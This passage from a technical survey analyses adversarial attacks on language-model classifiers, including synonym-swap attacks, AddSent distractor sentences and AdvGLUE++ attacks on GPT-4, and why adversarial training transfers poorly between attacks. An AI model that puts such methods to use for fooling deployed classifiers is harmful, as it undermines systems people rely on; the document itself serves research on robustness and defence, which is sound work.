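AdvGLUE is fairer in this respect, because Wang and colleagues trained the BERT and RoBERTa baselines with different random seeds from those used for the models they had attacked. The table gives average scores in percent. ELECTRA, T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa are other pretrained language models of the period.

| Model | AdvGLUE | Ordinary GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.7 | 85.8 |
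| BERT with SMART | 30.3 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa | 50.2 | 91.4 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 53.7 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 50.5 | 92.3 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 46.0 | 89.1 |
| ELECTRA | 41.7 | 93.2 |
| T5 | 56.8 | 90.4 |
| ALBERT | 59.2 | 91.9 |
| DeBERTa | 60.9 | 92.7 |

The paper calls SMART and FreeLB "particularly helpful" for RoBERTa, which overstates FreeLB's benefit, since it added only 0.3 points. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points according to the table (the text gives 3.71) but lowered BERT's by 3.4. InfoBERT did worse than no robust training, although its low score on ordinary GLUE suggests that something went wrong in training. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, without robust training, beat every model that had it, which is relevant to whether architecture and pretraining limit robustness.

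Even SMART's gain for RoBERTa depends on one small task, RTE, which has 304 test items. Accuracy on RTE rose from 45.4% to 70.4%, while the average of the other four tasks fell from 51.4 to 49.5. FreeLB's average was flat, but it gained 17 points on RTE and 10 on QNLI and lost 16 on MNLI and 13 on QQP. With swings this large on a single training run, a 3-point difference in the average is weak evidence of a real gain. The comparison also favoured the hardened models. Wang and colleagues searched over settings for SMART and FreeLB and reported the best results, but trained RoBERTa with one learning rate and a fixed number of passes.

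The scores by type of attack are more informative. Each figure is again an average over tasks, in percent.

| Type of text (test items) | RoBERTa | With SMART | With FreeLB | With InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler swaps (431) | 56.5 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| TextBugger typos (933) | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| BERT-Attack swaps (324) | 60.5 | 65.1 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| PSO swaps (496) | 49.8 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
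| CompAttack (362) | 55.9 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Changed syntax (672) | 50.5 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 44.6 |
| Distractions (1,013) | 41.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 31.5 |
| CheckList (303) | 37.8 | 39.3 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
| StressTest (194) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| ANLI (193) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
| AdvSQuAD (57) | 35.1 | 31.6 | 64.9 | 43.9 |

SMART helped RoBERTa against synonym swaps from every source, most of all PSO. It did almost nothing for typos and made distractions slightly more damaging. A plausible reason is that embedding-space training moves a sentence's vectors but never adds or removes any. A synonym often replaces one vector with another, whereas a distraction adds vectors, and so do many typos, because RoBERTa splits unfamiliar words into fragments. SMART's improvement on changed syntax fits this explanation less well, since a paraphrase also changes the number of words. The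 explanation also doesn't account for SMART lowering BERT's score on ten of the eleven types, including PSO's swaps.

FreeLB shows almost the opposite pattern of results. In this run, it gave RoBERTa little protection against synonyms and lowered its scores on four of the five word-level types. But it raised scores by about 30 points on CheckList and AdvSQuAD, which consist of items that people designed rather than the output of a rewording search.

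Some of these figures are based on very few texts. The PSO category has 496 items, but only 27 belong to RTE, and RTE counts as much as any other task in the average. One more correct answer among those 27 raises the category's score by 0.7 points. If SMART's gain on those 27 items matched its 25-point gain on RTE as a whole, they would account for 5 of the 13 points it gained against PSO.

### How much AdvGLUE reveals about transfer

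AdvGLUE tests whether training on small vector shifts protects against changes to the text. None of the ten models had trained on any of the 14 attacks, so the benchmark cannot show whether training on TextFooler's swaps protects against typos, the kind of question that the TextAttack grid and Yoo and Qi's tables addressed.

AdvGLUE is also a fixed test, made of texts that Wang and colleagues selected because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. A model that merely makes different mistakes has an advantage on such texts. The team acknowledged this objection but answered that the selected texts expose weaknesses common to many models. Their evidence is that ELECTRA, which was not among the attacked models, still scored below RoBERTa. But ELECTRA matched or beat RoBERTa on sentiment, QNLI and QQP. Its average is low because it scored well below chance on MNLI and RTE, so its results support the team's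 answer on two tasks at most.

The RoBERTa baseline shows more clearly how much the selection of texts matters. Every word-level text in AdvGLUE had fooled a RoBERTa, an ensemble of RoBERTas and a BERT. Another RoBERTa, with a different random seed and no robust training, still classified 50% to 60% of each type correctly. Yoo and Qi's stored texts had no such baseline.

### Vector shifts and rewordings under fresh attacks

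Fresh attacks avoid the selection problem. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) ran four of them (TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO) against BERT models trained in different ways. They used two basic forms of embedding-space training. One, which they call PGD-AT, trains the model to give the correct label on shifted vectors. The other, LDS, is much like SMART and penalizes disagreement between the model's answers on the original and shifted vectors. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the film-review datasets MR and IMDB, so lower is better.

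| Training | A2T: MR / IMDB | TextFooler: MR / IMDB | All four attacks: MR / IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.8 / 59.5 | 82.1 / 80.6 | 62.0 / 63.8 |
| A2T | 27.6 / 51.1 | 77.9 / 86.5 | 56.1 / 59.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 30.8 / 43.7 | 79.7 / 65.3 | 57.2 / 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 26.5 / 49.4 | 79.3 / 72.8 | 56.1 / 52.6 |
| Back-translation | 30.4 / 36.4 | 72.8 / 45.9 | 56.5 / 41.6 |
| PGD-AT | 20.9 / 43.0 | 87.8 / 94.7 | 60.5 / 66.2 |
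| LDS | 22.3 / 56.9 | 88.6 / 91.5 | 61.5 / 71.4 |

On average, embedding-space training barely helped on MR and made BERT easier to attack on IMDB. But PGD-AT protected BERT against A2T better than training on A2T itself did, while leaving it more vulnerable to TextFooler on both datasets.

The limits each attack places on its synonyms may explain this, since A2T's closer synonyms are more likely than TextFooler's to resemble a small vector shift. Another possibility is that A2T uses its few permitted changes on the wrong words, although damaging swaps still exist. It chooses which words to replace based on gradients, and training on shifted vectors changes those gradients. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them, so it would not have this problem. Giving A2T the deletion ranking and attacking the same models again would distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has run that experiment.

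Embedding-space training had other benefits. PGD-AT raised clean accuracy on MR from 85.3% to 86.6%, while the three text-space methods lowered it by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. On IMDB, PGD-AT took 158 minutes, compared with 1,600 for A2T training and 79 for ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy gain is consistent with the original purpose of SMART and FreeLB, which was to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

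Altinisik and colleagues conclude that text-space adversarial training gives better robustness than either embedding-space training or ordinary data augmentation. In their results, it does beat embedding-space training on average. But back-translation, a form of ordinary data augmentation, beat all three text-space methods by a wide margin on IMDB and came within half a point of the best of them on MR. Back-translation also did surprisingly well in Yoo and Qi's experiments.

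The two studies disagree on one important point, which is how training affects TextFooler's success on IMDB. In Yoo and Qi's tests, A2T training made TextFooler much less successful, and training on the variant A2T-MLM made it slightly more successful. Altinisik and colleagues found almost the reverse. A2T training raised TextFooler's success rate by 6 points, and A2T-MLM training cut it by 15. Both studies used nominally the same attack, training methods and dataset, and the cause of the disagreement is unknown. It is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single result in these tables, particularly as Altinisik and colleagues tested only a small BERT on sentiment tasks.

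### Larger models and AdvGLUE++

General-purpose language models soon beat the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard without any training on the benchmark. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave both models the tasks as plain questions. GPT-4 scored 78.4% and GPT-3.5 67.4%, compared with 65.8% for the best leaderboard model. GPT-4 scored about 10 points lower than on the unaltered texts, and the leaderboard model scored 27 points lower. A single annotator in the AdvGLUE project agreed with the majority on 85% to 92% of the texts that had passed the filters, depending on the task. Warning GPT-4 in the prompt about typos and synonym substitutions made almost no difference.

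Attack success rates against GPT-4 were still uneven, averaging 20% for word-level attacks and 32% for sentence-level attacks. The selection problem also remained, since these texts had all fooled BERT and RoBERTa.

*DecodingTrust* therefore introduced a second set, AdvGLUE++, made by running five word-level attacks against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three newer open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 63.3% and GPT-3.5's to between 49.2% and 59.7%, depending on which of the three models the attacks had targeted. *DecodingTrust* presents this as evidence that both models are still vulnerable to strong attacks.

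Weakness in the models may not explain the whole fall. The description of how the team generated AdvGLUE++ mentions no check by human annotators, and annotators had rejected most of the word-level texts that reached them for the original benchmark. The pattern of scores is also suspicious. On sentiment, GPT-4 scored between 77% and 85% on AdvGLUE++, up from 70% on AdvGLUE. On QQP, a yes-or-no task where guessing would give about 50%, it dropped from 92% to 23% for texts made against Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 dropped to 25%. Many of the answers counted as wrong were probably right. If an attack replaces a key word in one of two matching questions, the questions may no longer match, and a model that correctly labels them as different is marked wrong.

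Researchers still use AdvGLUE++, but mainly to compare general-purpose models rather than methods of hardening them. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, uses it to measure how much robustness language models lose when they are compressed. The most recent broad comparison is *aiXamine* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 leads it by a wide margin, and most other commercial models score between 61 and 72. Google's much smaller open model Gemma 4 31B scores 75.2, higher than every commercial model except Gemini 3. These scores also cover prompt attacks, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 78.4%.

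Larger models did better on AdvGLUE in that comparison, but much of their advantage disappeared on AdvGLUE++. *aiXamine* takes this as a sign that scale alone does not make a model robust. Wrong labels in AdvGLUE++ would produce the same pattern, because they count correct answers as errors and so lower the scores of the most accurate models the most.

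## First explanation: models learned the marks of the training attack

Adversarial training rewards a model for giving the right label, regardless of how it arrives at that label. A model can learn that "spotless" and "perfect" mean much the same, or it can learn what the attack's output looks like and discount whatever looks out of place. If hardened models mostly learned to spot the attack's output, they would resist their training attack but not an attack whose output looks different.

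Suppose a simple classifier gives every word a score and calls a text positive if the total is above zero. In "Perfect performance by the actor", "perfect" scores 3 and the other words add up to 0.5. An attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless", which scores −2, so the total falls to −1.5. Training on this text with the label "positive" can teach the classifier the synonym by raising the score of "spotless". But it can also teach the classifier to score any odd-looking word as 0, which brings the total to 0.5 and gives the right answer. The second lesson is easier to learn because a single rule covers thousands of substitutions, while the classifier has to learn synonyms one at a time.

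The rule depends on attacks behaving regularly, and they do. TextFooler, for example, always targets the most influential words and favours substitutes that push the model towards the wrong label, so an odd word in its output is usually also misleading.

Attacks that change the meaning make the shortcut even more attractive. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, show one that turns "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic". Adversarial training would keep the label "negative". A model that understands the new sentence would then get it wrong, and a model that spots the substitution could get it right. Such cases are common. Crowd workers judged that only 48% to 52% of the attacked texts in the three sentiment datasets kept their original label. (In the two-label datasets a neutral rating counted as a lost label, so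 the rest had not all reversed their meaning.)

### Distractor sentences in question answering

The oldest and best demonstration that adversarial training can teach models the marks of an attack comes from Jia and Liang (2017). In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, turns a slightly altered question and a fake answer into a statement, then adds it to the end of the paragraph. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer is John Elway, but after AddSent added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

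Jia and Liang then retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original paragraphs and on paragraphs containing such distractors. They tested it on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers ("Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean"). The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

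| Training | Unaltered paragraphs | Under AddSent | Under AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| With AddSent distractors | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

Retraining added 35.6 points on AddSent and only 4.9 on the variant, so the model clearly hadn't learned to check whether a sentence answers the question. Jia and Liang suggest that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. It probably learned something a little subtler, because its score on unaltered paragraphs barely fell even though their last sentence sometimes contains the answer.

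Wang and Bansal (2018) used a stronger model to separate the effects of the two changes in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. After AddSent training, the model scored 79.6 with the distractor at the end, 52.0 with the distractor at the start, and 46.9 when the fake answers were new as well. Without this training, it scored about 42 on all three. Most of the loss therefore came from moving the distractor. They then trained the model with distractors in random positions and a much larger stock of fake answers, and it scored between 76 and 78 on every version. The model could learn to handle distractors more generally once it could no longer recognize them by their position or by familiar fake answers.

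However, AddSent inserts text rather than rewording it. A model fooled by AddSent treats two different statements as equivalent, which is the opposite of failing to recognize that a reworded statement means the same thing. A sentence that always appears in the same place is also much easier to spot than a swapped word, which can appear anywhere. These experiments show that models can learn the shortcut, but only experiments on reworded text can provide evidence that it explains weak transfer between rewording attacks.

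### Rare words and other marks in reworded text

Substitutes do differ from the words they replace in how often they occur in the training data. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted both for PWWS, for a genetic attack that recombines candidate texts, and for a baseline that replaces random words with random WordNet synonyms. The table gives the average natural logarithm of the counts for attacks on RoBERTa, with the replaced words first and the substitutes second.

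| Method | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 7.6 / 3.4 | 5.4 / 2.1 |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 / 3.7 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
| PWWS | 6.9 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 2.9 |

A difference of 2.5, as for PWWS on IMDB, means the substitutes are typically about 12 times rarer. On SST-2, much of the gap comes from substitutes that never occur in the training data. Without them, the PWWS gap shrinks from 1.9 to 0.8, which means the remaining substitutes are typically about two times rarer.

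The random baseline leaves the largest gap, even though it doesn't search for the model's mistakes, so most of this mark must come from the source of the synonyms. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

Mozes and colleagues built a detector on this finding. It replaces the rare words in a text with more common words of similar meaning, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original answer drops by more than a set amount. On IMDB it caught 76% of the successful PWWS texts and 82% of those from the genetic attack, while wrongly flagging 9% of ordinary reviews. The replacements also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the PWWS texts from 41.0% to 75.4% with no retraining. In one example, PWWS had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and the detector restored both words.

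Word frequency is only one of the marks. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common substitution methods often produce words that are ungrammatical or have the wrong sense, and that the usual grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms. A language model can learn such patterns from examples. Asthana and colleagues trained a BERT to distinguish attacked texts from clean ones using only the text, and it was right 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. When it also had to identify the attack, choosing from 12 answers including "none", it was right 46% to 78% of the time, far above the 8% expected from guessing. The hardened models in most transfer tests are BERTs or close relatives, so they could surely learn the same marks.

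It is unclear whether hardened models learn the marks of the training attack. Asthana and colleagues trained their BERT to recognise attacks, while a hardened model only has to give the right label. Neither they nor Mozes and colleagues looked inside a hardened model to see what it relied on.

Shared marks can also help robustness transfer from one attack to another. Typos are an extreme case of rare words, so a model that learned from TextFooler to discount rare words should also resist typos. This might be why TextFooler training protected TextAttack's LSTM so well against DeepWordBug. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) reports that training classifiers of abusive language on several related attacks also helped against one left out of training, and suggests that the attacks may share underlying patterns.

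The results in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) fit this explanation well. The paper tested attacks that add a sentence naming one of the possible answers. Training on one family of these attacks weakened the other families almost as much as the one used in training, and the paper concludes that the surface form carries over regardless of the template. The marks explanation predicts good transfer between attacks whose output looks alike and poor transfer elsewhere. But attacks with similar output usually permit similar rewordings, so the second explanation predicts much the same pattern.

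### Inoculation by fine-tuning

How quickly a model adapts is a clue to what it has learned. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models that did well on a standard dataset and badly on a "challenge" set built to expose a weakness. They trained each model further on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on new examples from both datasets.

They distinguish three outcomes. If the model now does well on both datasets, its original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the score on the original data falls, the two datasets conflict, for instance because one contains a pattern that gives away the label.

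Two of their challenge sets add an empty phrase, such as "and true is true", to the second sentence of an entailment pair. An entailment model called ESIM needed only 100 examples to recover over 90% of the accuracy it had lost to these phrases, and it kept its accuracy on the original data. A hundred examples are too few to teach a model much about meaning, but enough to teach it to ignore a fixed phrase. On another set, which tests reasoning about numbers, ESIM recovered all of its lost accuracy with 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned any arithmetic, and found that three simple rules could solve over 80% of the set. For example, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

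By contrast, further training barely helped on misspellings, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters. This set is the closest of the group to a rewording attack, and it shows a limit of the shortcut, because discounting a damaged word helps only if the other words are enough to determine the answer.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Diversify Your Datasets* that the first outcome is harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues allowed. A model that does well on new examples from the same challenge set may have learned the skill, or only patterns specific to that set. To tell which, they varied one property at a time between training and test. BERT seemed to master number comparisons after about 10,000 examples when the training and test numbers came from the same wide range. When they trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79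 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect that it mostly memorized particular pairs of numbers.

BERT did better on a grammatical test, recognising that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". Training on one verb carried over well to others, but training on simple sentences helped less with complex ones. The model seems to have learned much of the rule behind this real rewording, so fine-tuning on examples from a template can teach more than the template.

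### Robust overfitting

A model can also memorize the attacked training texts themselves. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT with FreeLB, InfoBERT and a related method, TAVAT, for up to 100 passes over SST-2. The loss under PGD's shifts of the word vectors fell to nearly zero on the training data within a few passes, but only rose on the test data. They call this robust overfitting, after a similar finding in image classification.

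Zhu and Rao also attacked the training texts from new random starting points. The models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still resisted, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the attack took more steps than in training. Zhu and Rao conclude that the models had memorized the adversarial data and overfitted to the kind of attack used in training.

This supports the marks explanation less than it may seem to. A model that has learned an attack's marks should do well on any text the attack has altered, including new ones. The overfitted models did badly on new texts under the same attack, which suggests that they memorized the training texts instead of learning the marks. The rising loss may also exaggerate the damage, because loss grows when a model becomes more confident in its mistakes, even if it makes no more of them.

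Zhu and Rao's remedy, flooding, stops the training loss J from settling below a chosen level b by minimizing |J − b| + b instead of J. Flooding kept the test loss under PGD low and steady, but it did not help much against TextFooler. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 8.9% to 11.9% with FreeLB and from 6.3% to 6.8% with InfoBERT, but fell from 14.6% to 11.2% with TAVAT. The results for DeBERTa on news articles were similarly mixed. If memorization were the main reason that embedding-space training protects poorly against rewordings, flooding should have helped much more. Zhu and Rao did not measure robust overfitting with text attacks, so text-space training may still suffer from it more.

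### The same synonyms with different searches

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) provides the most informative evidence against the marks explanation. Ivgi and Berant varied only how rewordings were chosen from a fixed set of permitted ones. All substitutes came from the same synonym dictionary. Each had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced, keep the passage similar in meaning, and not make it much less probable according to the language model GPT-2. At most about a tenth of the words could change. Graduate students labelled 96% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals, so this training rarely rewarded a model for misreading a text.

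Ivgi and Berant compared offline and online training with random training, which adds randomly chosen rewordings of each example. Their online training repeats the search at every step. They used TextFooler's search and one of their own, BFF, which can return to an earlier rewording when a promising series of changes fails. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, counting a text as correct only if neither search found a rewording that the model got wrong. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

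| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| Random, 1 per example | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Random, 4 per example | 83.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| Random, 8 per example | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 |
| Offline, BFF | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 |
| Online, BFF | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |

Ivgi and Berant report that four to eight random rewordings per example do as well as offline training or better. This is clearly true on IMDB. On BoolQ, eight random rewordings come within a point of offline BFF, but four fall short by about four points. The comparison also sets several random rewordings against a single searched one. With one of each, the searched one helped far more on BoolQ. On IMDB, eight random rewordings made training 8 times slower than usual, while the offline searches made it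 56 to 60 times slower. But on BoolQ, random training was slightly slower than offline TextFooler.

The marks explanation still doesn't easily account for the success of random training. Randomly chosen rewordings carry no trace of a search, since they don't favour important words or damaging substitutes. Yet training on them raised accuracy under attack on IMDB by almost 20 points, so a model can gain robustness against a search without learning the marks it leaves.

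Ivgi and Berant also attacked each model with every search separately, including a genetic search that no model had trained on. The figures are accuracy under attack on IMDB and BoolQ, in that order.

| Training | TextFooler | BFF | Random | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2 / 67.7 | 49.9 / 50.2 | 73.1 / 62.1 | 54.1 / 52.0 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 77.5 / 75.0 | 52.5 / 61.5 | 67.7 / 71.0 | 56.7 / 63.4 |
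| Offline, BFF | 76.9 / 74.8 | 58.6 / 64.7 | 75.4 / 70.9 | 64.1 / 65.2 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.2 / 74.8 | 69.7 / 65.3 | 81.1 / 73.4 | 73.7 / 67.4 |
| Online, BFF | 84.9 / 76.1 | 79.0 / 69.0 | 87.0 / 75.1 | 81.9 / 70.3 |

Most of the protection carried over from one attack to the other. On IMDB, online TextFooler training raised accuracy under BFF by 19.8 points, which is 68% of the 29.1-point gain from training on BFF itself. On BoolQ the share was 80%. Online BFF training protected against TextFooler slightly better than TextFooler training did.

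Offline TextFooler training on IMDB is the exception. It provided only 30% of the direct benefit against BFF, and it lowered accuracy under random rewordings from 73.1% to 67.7%. We would expect this from a model that had learned the patterns of one search. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that search marks do matter when the attacked texts are few and come from one fixed model.

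These shares are much higher than those for A2T training against its language-model variant (3% to about half), which uses the same search but a different source of substitutes. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training methods differ, but changing the source of substitutes seems to hurt transfer much more than changing the search does.

### Marks of the synonym source

Ivgi and Berant's design largely separates the patterns a search produces from the content of the invariance set. But because every training method and every attack used the same dictionary, it can't distinguish a model that has learned the synonyms from one that has learned to recognise words typical of that dictionary. Random rewordings contain such words too. Mozes and colleagues found that random substitution left a wider frequency gap than either the genetic attack or PWWS. Ivgi and Berant's filter for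 improbable wording probably removed the worst cases, but they did not report the word frequencies of the remaining substitutes.

Their models kept their accuracy on unaltered text, but they could still have learned to discount rare words, because few reviews depend on one. When the detector of Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words throughout ordinary reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

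A better test would use unaltered reviews whose verdict depends on a single rare word. After hardening, a model should do worse on these reviews if it has learned to discount such words, but not if it has learned synonyms. Another test would attack the hardened models with equally close and equally common synonyms from a different dictionary. Ivgi and Berant leave transfer between sets of rewordings to future work.

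Some transfer is hard to attribute to learned marks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that give a text a number instead of a label, including reward models, which rate the answers of other language models. Training against inserted content typically protected less against word swaps than against further insertions. But the protection transferred to word swaps more strongly in reward models, where it was greater than the protection from embedding-space training with PGD. An inserted passage and a swapped word have no obvious mark in common, so the reward models probably learned something broader than what inserted text looks like.

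## Second explanation: training covered too few rewordings

A model can learn exactly what adversarial training teaches and still be easy to fool. Suppose a classifier has learned that "perfect", "spotless" and "flawless" mean much the same in a film review. It has learned something about meaning rather than an artifact of the attack. But if no training text contained "immaculate", it may still label "Immaculate performance by the actor" negative. If most adversarially trained models are like this, transfer should improve as training covers more rewordings.

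### Counting the rewordings

The main argument for this explanation is that a text has so many possible rewordings that training on a handful of them covers almost none. If each of N words has M substitutes, there are (M+1)^N − 1 rewordings, or about 1.2 × 10^19 for a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word. Longer texts have far more. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight substitutes per word, and the median IMDB review still had 10^31 rewordings.

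The task is easier than this count makes it look, because the 20-word sentence has only 160 single substitutions, and a model that had learned each of them perfectly would handle every combination. But small errors add up. If a review scores 2 points above the boundary between positive and negative, and each swap still lowers the score by 0.3 points after training, the label changes at the seventh swap.

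Coverage gets worse if the attacker also uses words that training left out. Suppose each substitute has a 70% chance of being in the trained set, independently of the others. A rewording that changes five words then has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of using only substitutes from the set. An attacker can do even better by looking for the missing words. If each word has eight substitutes, the chance that the set contains all eight is under 6%, so nearly every word has at least one substitute that the model never trained on.

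But a model can withstand rewordings that its training didn't cover. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on examples that a program had paraphrased once. The detectors held up on texts paraphrased twice, and adding such texts to the training data improved the detectors only marginally.

### Training on every combination at once

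Jia and colleagues found a way to train on all combinations of a fixed list of substitutes without generating any of them. They adapted interval bound propagation, a technique from image recognition that tracks the range of values each number inside the network could take.

It starts with the word vectors. For each position in the text, the method takes the vectors of the original word and all its listed substitutes, and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate:

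$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in W_i} e(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in W_i} e(w)_j$$

Here W_i contains the i-th word and its substitutes, and e(w)_j is the j-th number in the vector for w. These limits define a box that encloses all the vectors.

The method then computes the limits for each layer from those of the layer before. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. For a product of two numbers, it multiplies their limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. At the last layer, it has a range for each label's score. If the right label has the highest score even in the worst case, no combination of listed substitutes can change the answer.

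The worst case also gives an upper limit L̄ on the loss, which training can reduce along with the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big( (1-\kappa)\, L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\, \bar{L}(\theta,x,y) \Big)$$

The weight κ sets the balance between the two. Training begins with boxes shrunk to single points and gradually expands them to full size.

The limits can be much too loose. Suppose the vector for "perfect" is (3, 2) and the vector for "spotless" is (1, 0). A model subtracts the second number from the first and answers "positive" if the result is above zero, so both words score 1. But the box runs from 1 to 3 on the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 on the second, so the lowest possible score is 1 − 2 = −1. The method cannot guarantee the answer, even though no word lies in that corner of the box. Jia and colleagues therefore added a layer that learns to rearrange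 the vectors so that the boxes fit more tightly. Without it, they could guarantee the right answer on at most 52.2% of their IMDB development reviews.

They tested the result with a genetic attack that used the same list of substitutes. On IMDB, a convolutional network had 8% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 35% after training with four random rewordings of each review. Interval training raised this to 75%, and the method could guarantee 74.2%. Training with up to 64 random rewordings per review still left accuracy far below 75%.

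The pattern of gains fits the counting argument. On SNLI, where the attack changed only one short sentence, interval training beat training on random rewordings by 6.5 points for a simple bag-of-words model (75.0% against 68.5%), compared with 40 points on IMDB. Interval training also nearly eliminated the errors that took many swaps to cause, while training on random rewordings did not.

The two methods differ in severity as well as coverage, because interval training works on the worst case and random rewordings are mostly mild. Ivgi and Berant's online training reached a similar accuracy on IMDB with a few damaging rewordings, so a model does not need to train on every combination.

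Interval training also lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. Its guarantee covers only the listed substitutes for each word, which are at most eight of the word's neighbours in a vector space. If the list for "perfect" lacks "immaculate", the guarantee does not apply to a review in which "immaculate" replaces "perfect".

### The attacker's synonym list

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the attacker uses a different list of synonyms from the defence. They compared about a dozen defences under the same attacks, and gave three of them either the attacker's list or another one.

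SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), replaces words at random with neighbours from its list, both in training and in use. To classify a text, it generates many such copies and averages the answers. The more neighbours "perfect" and "spotless" share, the less swapping one for the other can change the average. If they share 90% of their neighbours, the swap shifts the probability of any label by at most 10 percentage points, so the answer stays correct if the right label leads by more than 20 points.

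*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), which mixes word vectors instead of swapping words. It replaces each word's vector with a random weighted average of the vectors for the word and its synonyms. Training then adjusts the weights to find more damaging mixtures. Like SAFER, DNE averages over several random copies of a text when classifying it.

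ASCC also trains on the most damaging mixture of synonym vectors it can find, but does no averaging after training. Because a mixture of ten words resembles none of them, *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty that pushes each mixture towards a single real word.

In their own papers, all three teams measured robustness against substitutes from the list they had given the defence. Li and colleagues instead built the attackers' list from tuned word vectors like those TextFooler uses, and the defenders' list from ordinary GloVe vectors. All models were versions of BERT that sorted news items from the AG News collection into four topics. The attacks could choose from 50 substitutes per word and change up to 30% of the words. Li and colleagues then repeated the test with defenders that had the attackers' list.

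Ordinary BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack, in percent, and the share of its gain over ordinary BERT that remained after the list changed.

| Defence | TextFooler: same list | TextFooler: other list | Gain kept | TextBugger: same list | TextBugger: other list | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 46% | 55.4 | 41.2 | 55% |
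| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 37% | 42.2 | 28.2 | 25% |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 46% | 44.2 | 37.0 | 65% |

For example, SAFER's gain under TextFooler fell from 27.5 points to 12.7. Each score comes from 1,000 texts, so sampling error is far too small to explain drops this large.

This is the best evidence that coverage matters, since only the list changed. It also counts somewhat against the view that models mainly learn the telltale signs of an attack. Both lists come from word vectors and presumably contain similarly rare words, so a model that had only learned to discount rare words should have kept most of its protection when the list changed.

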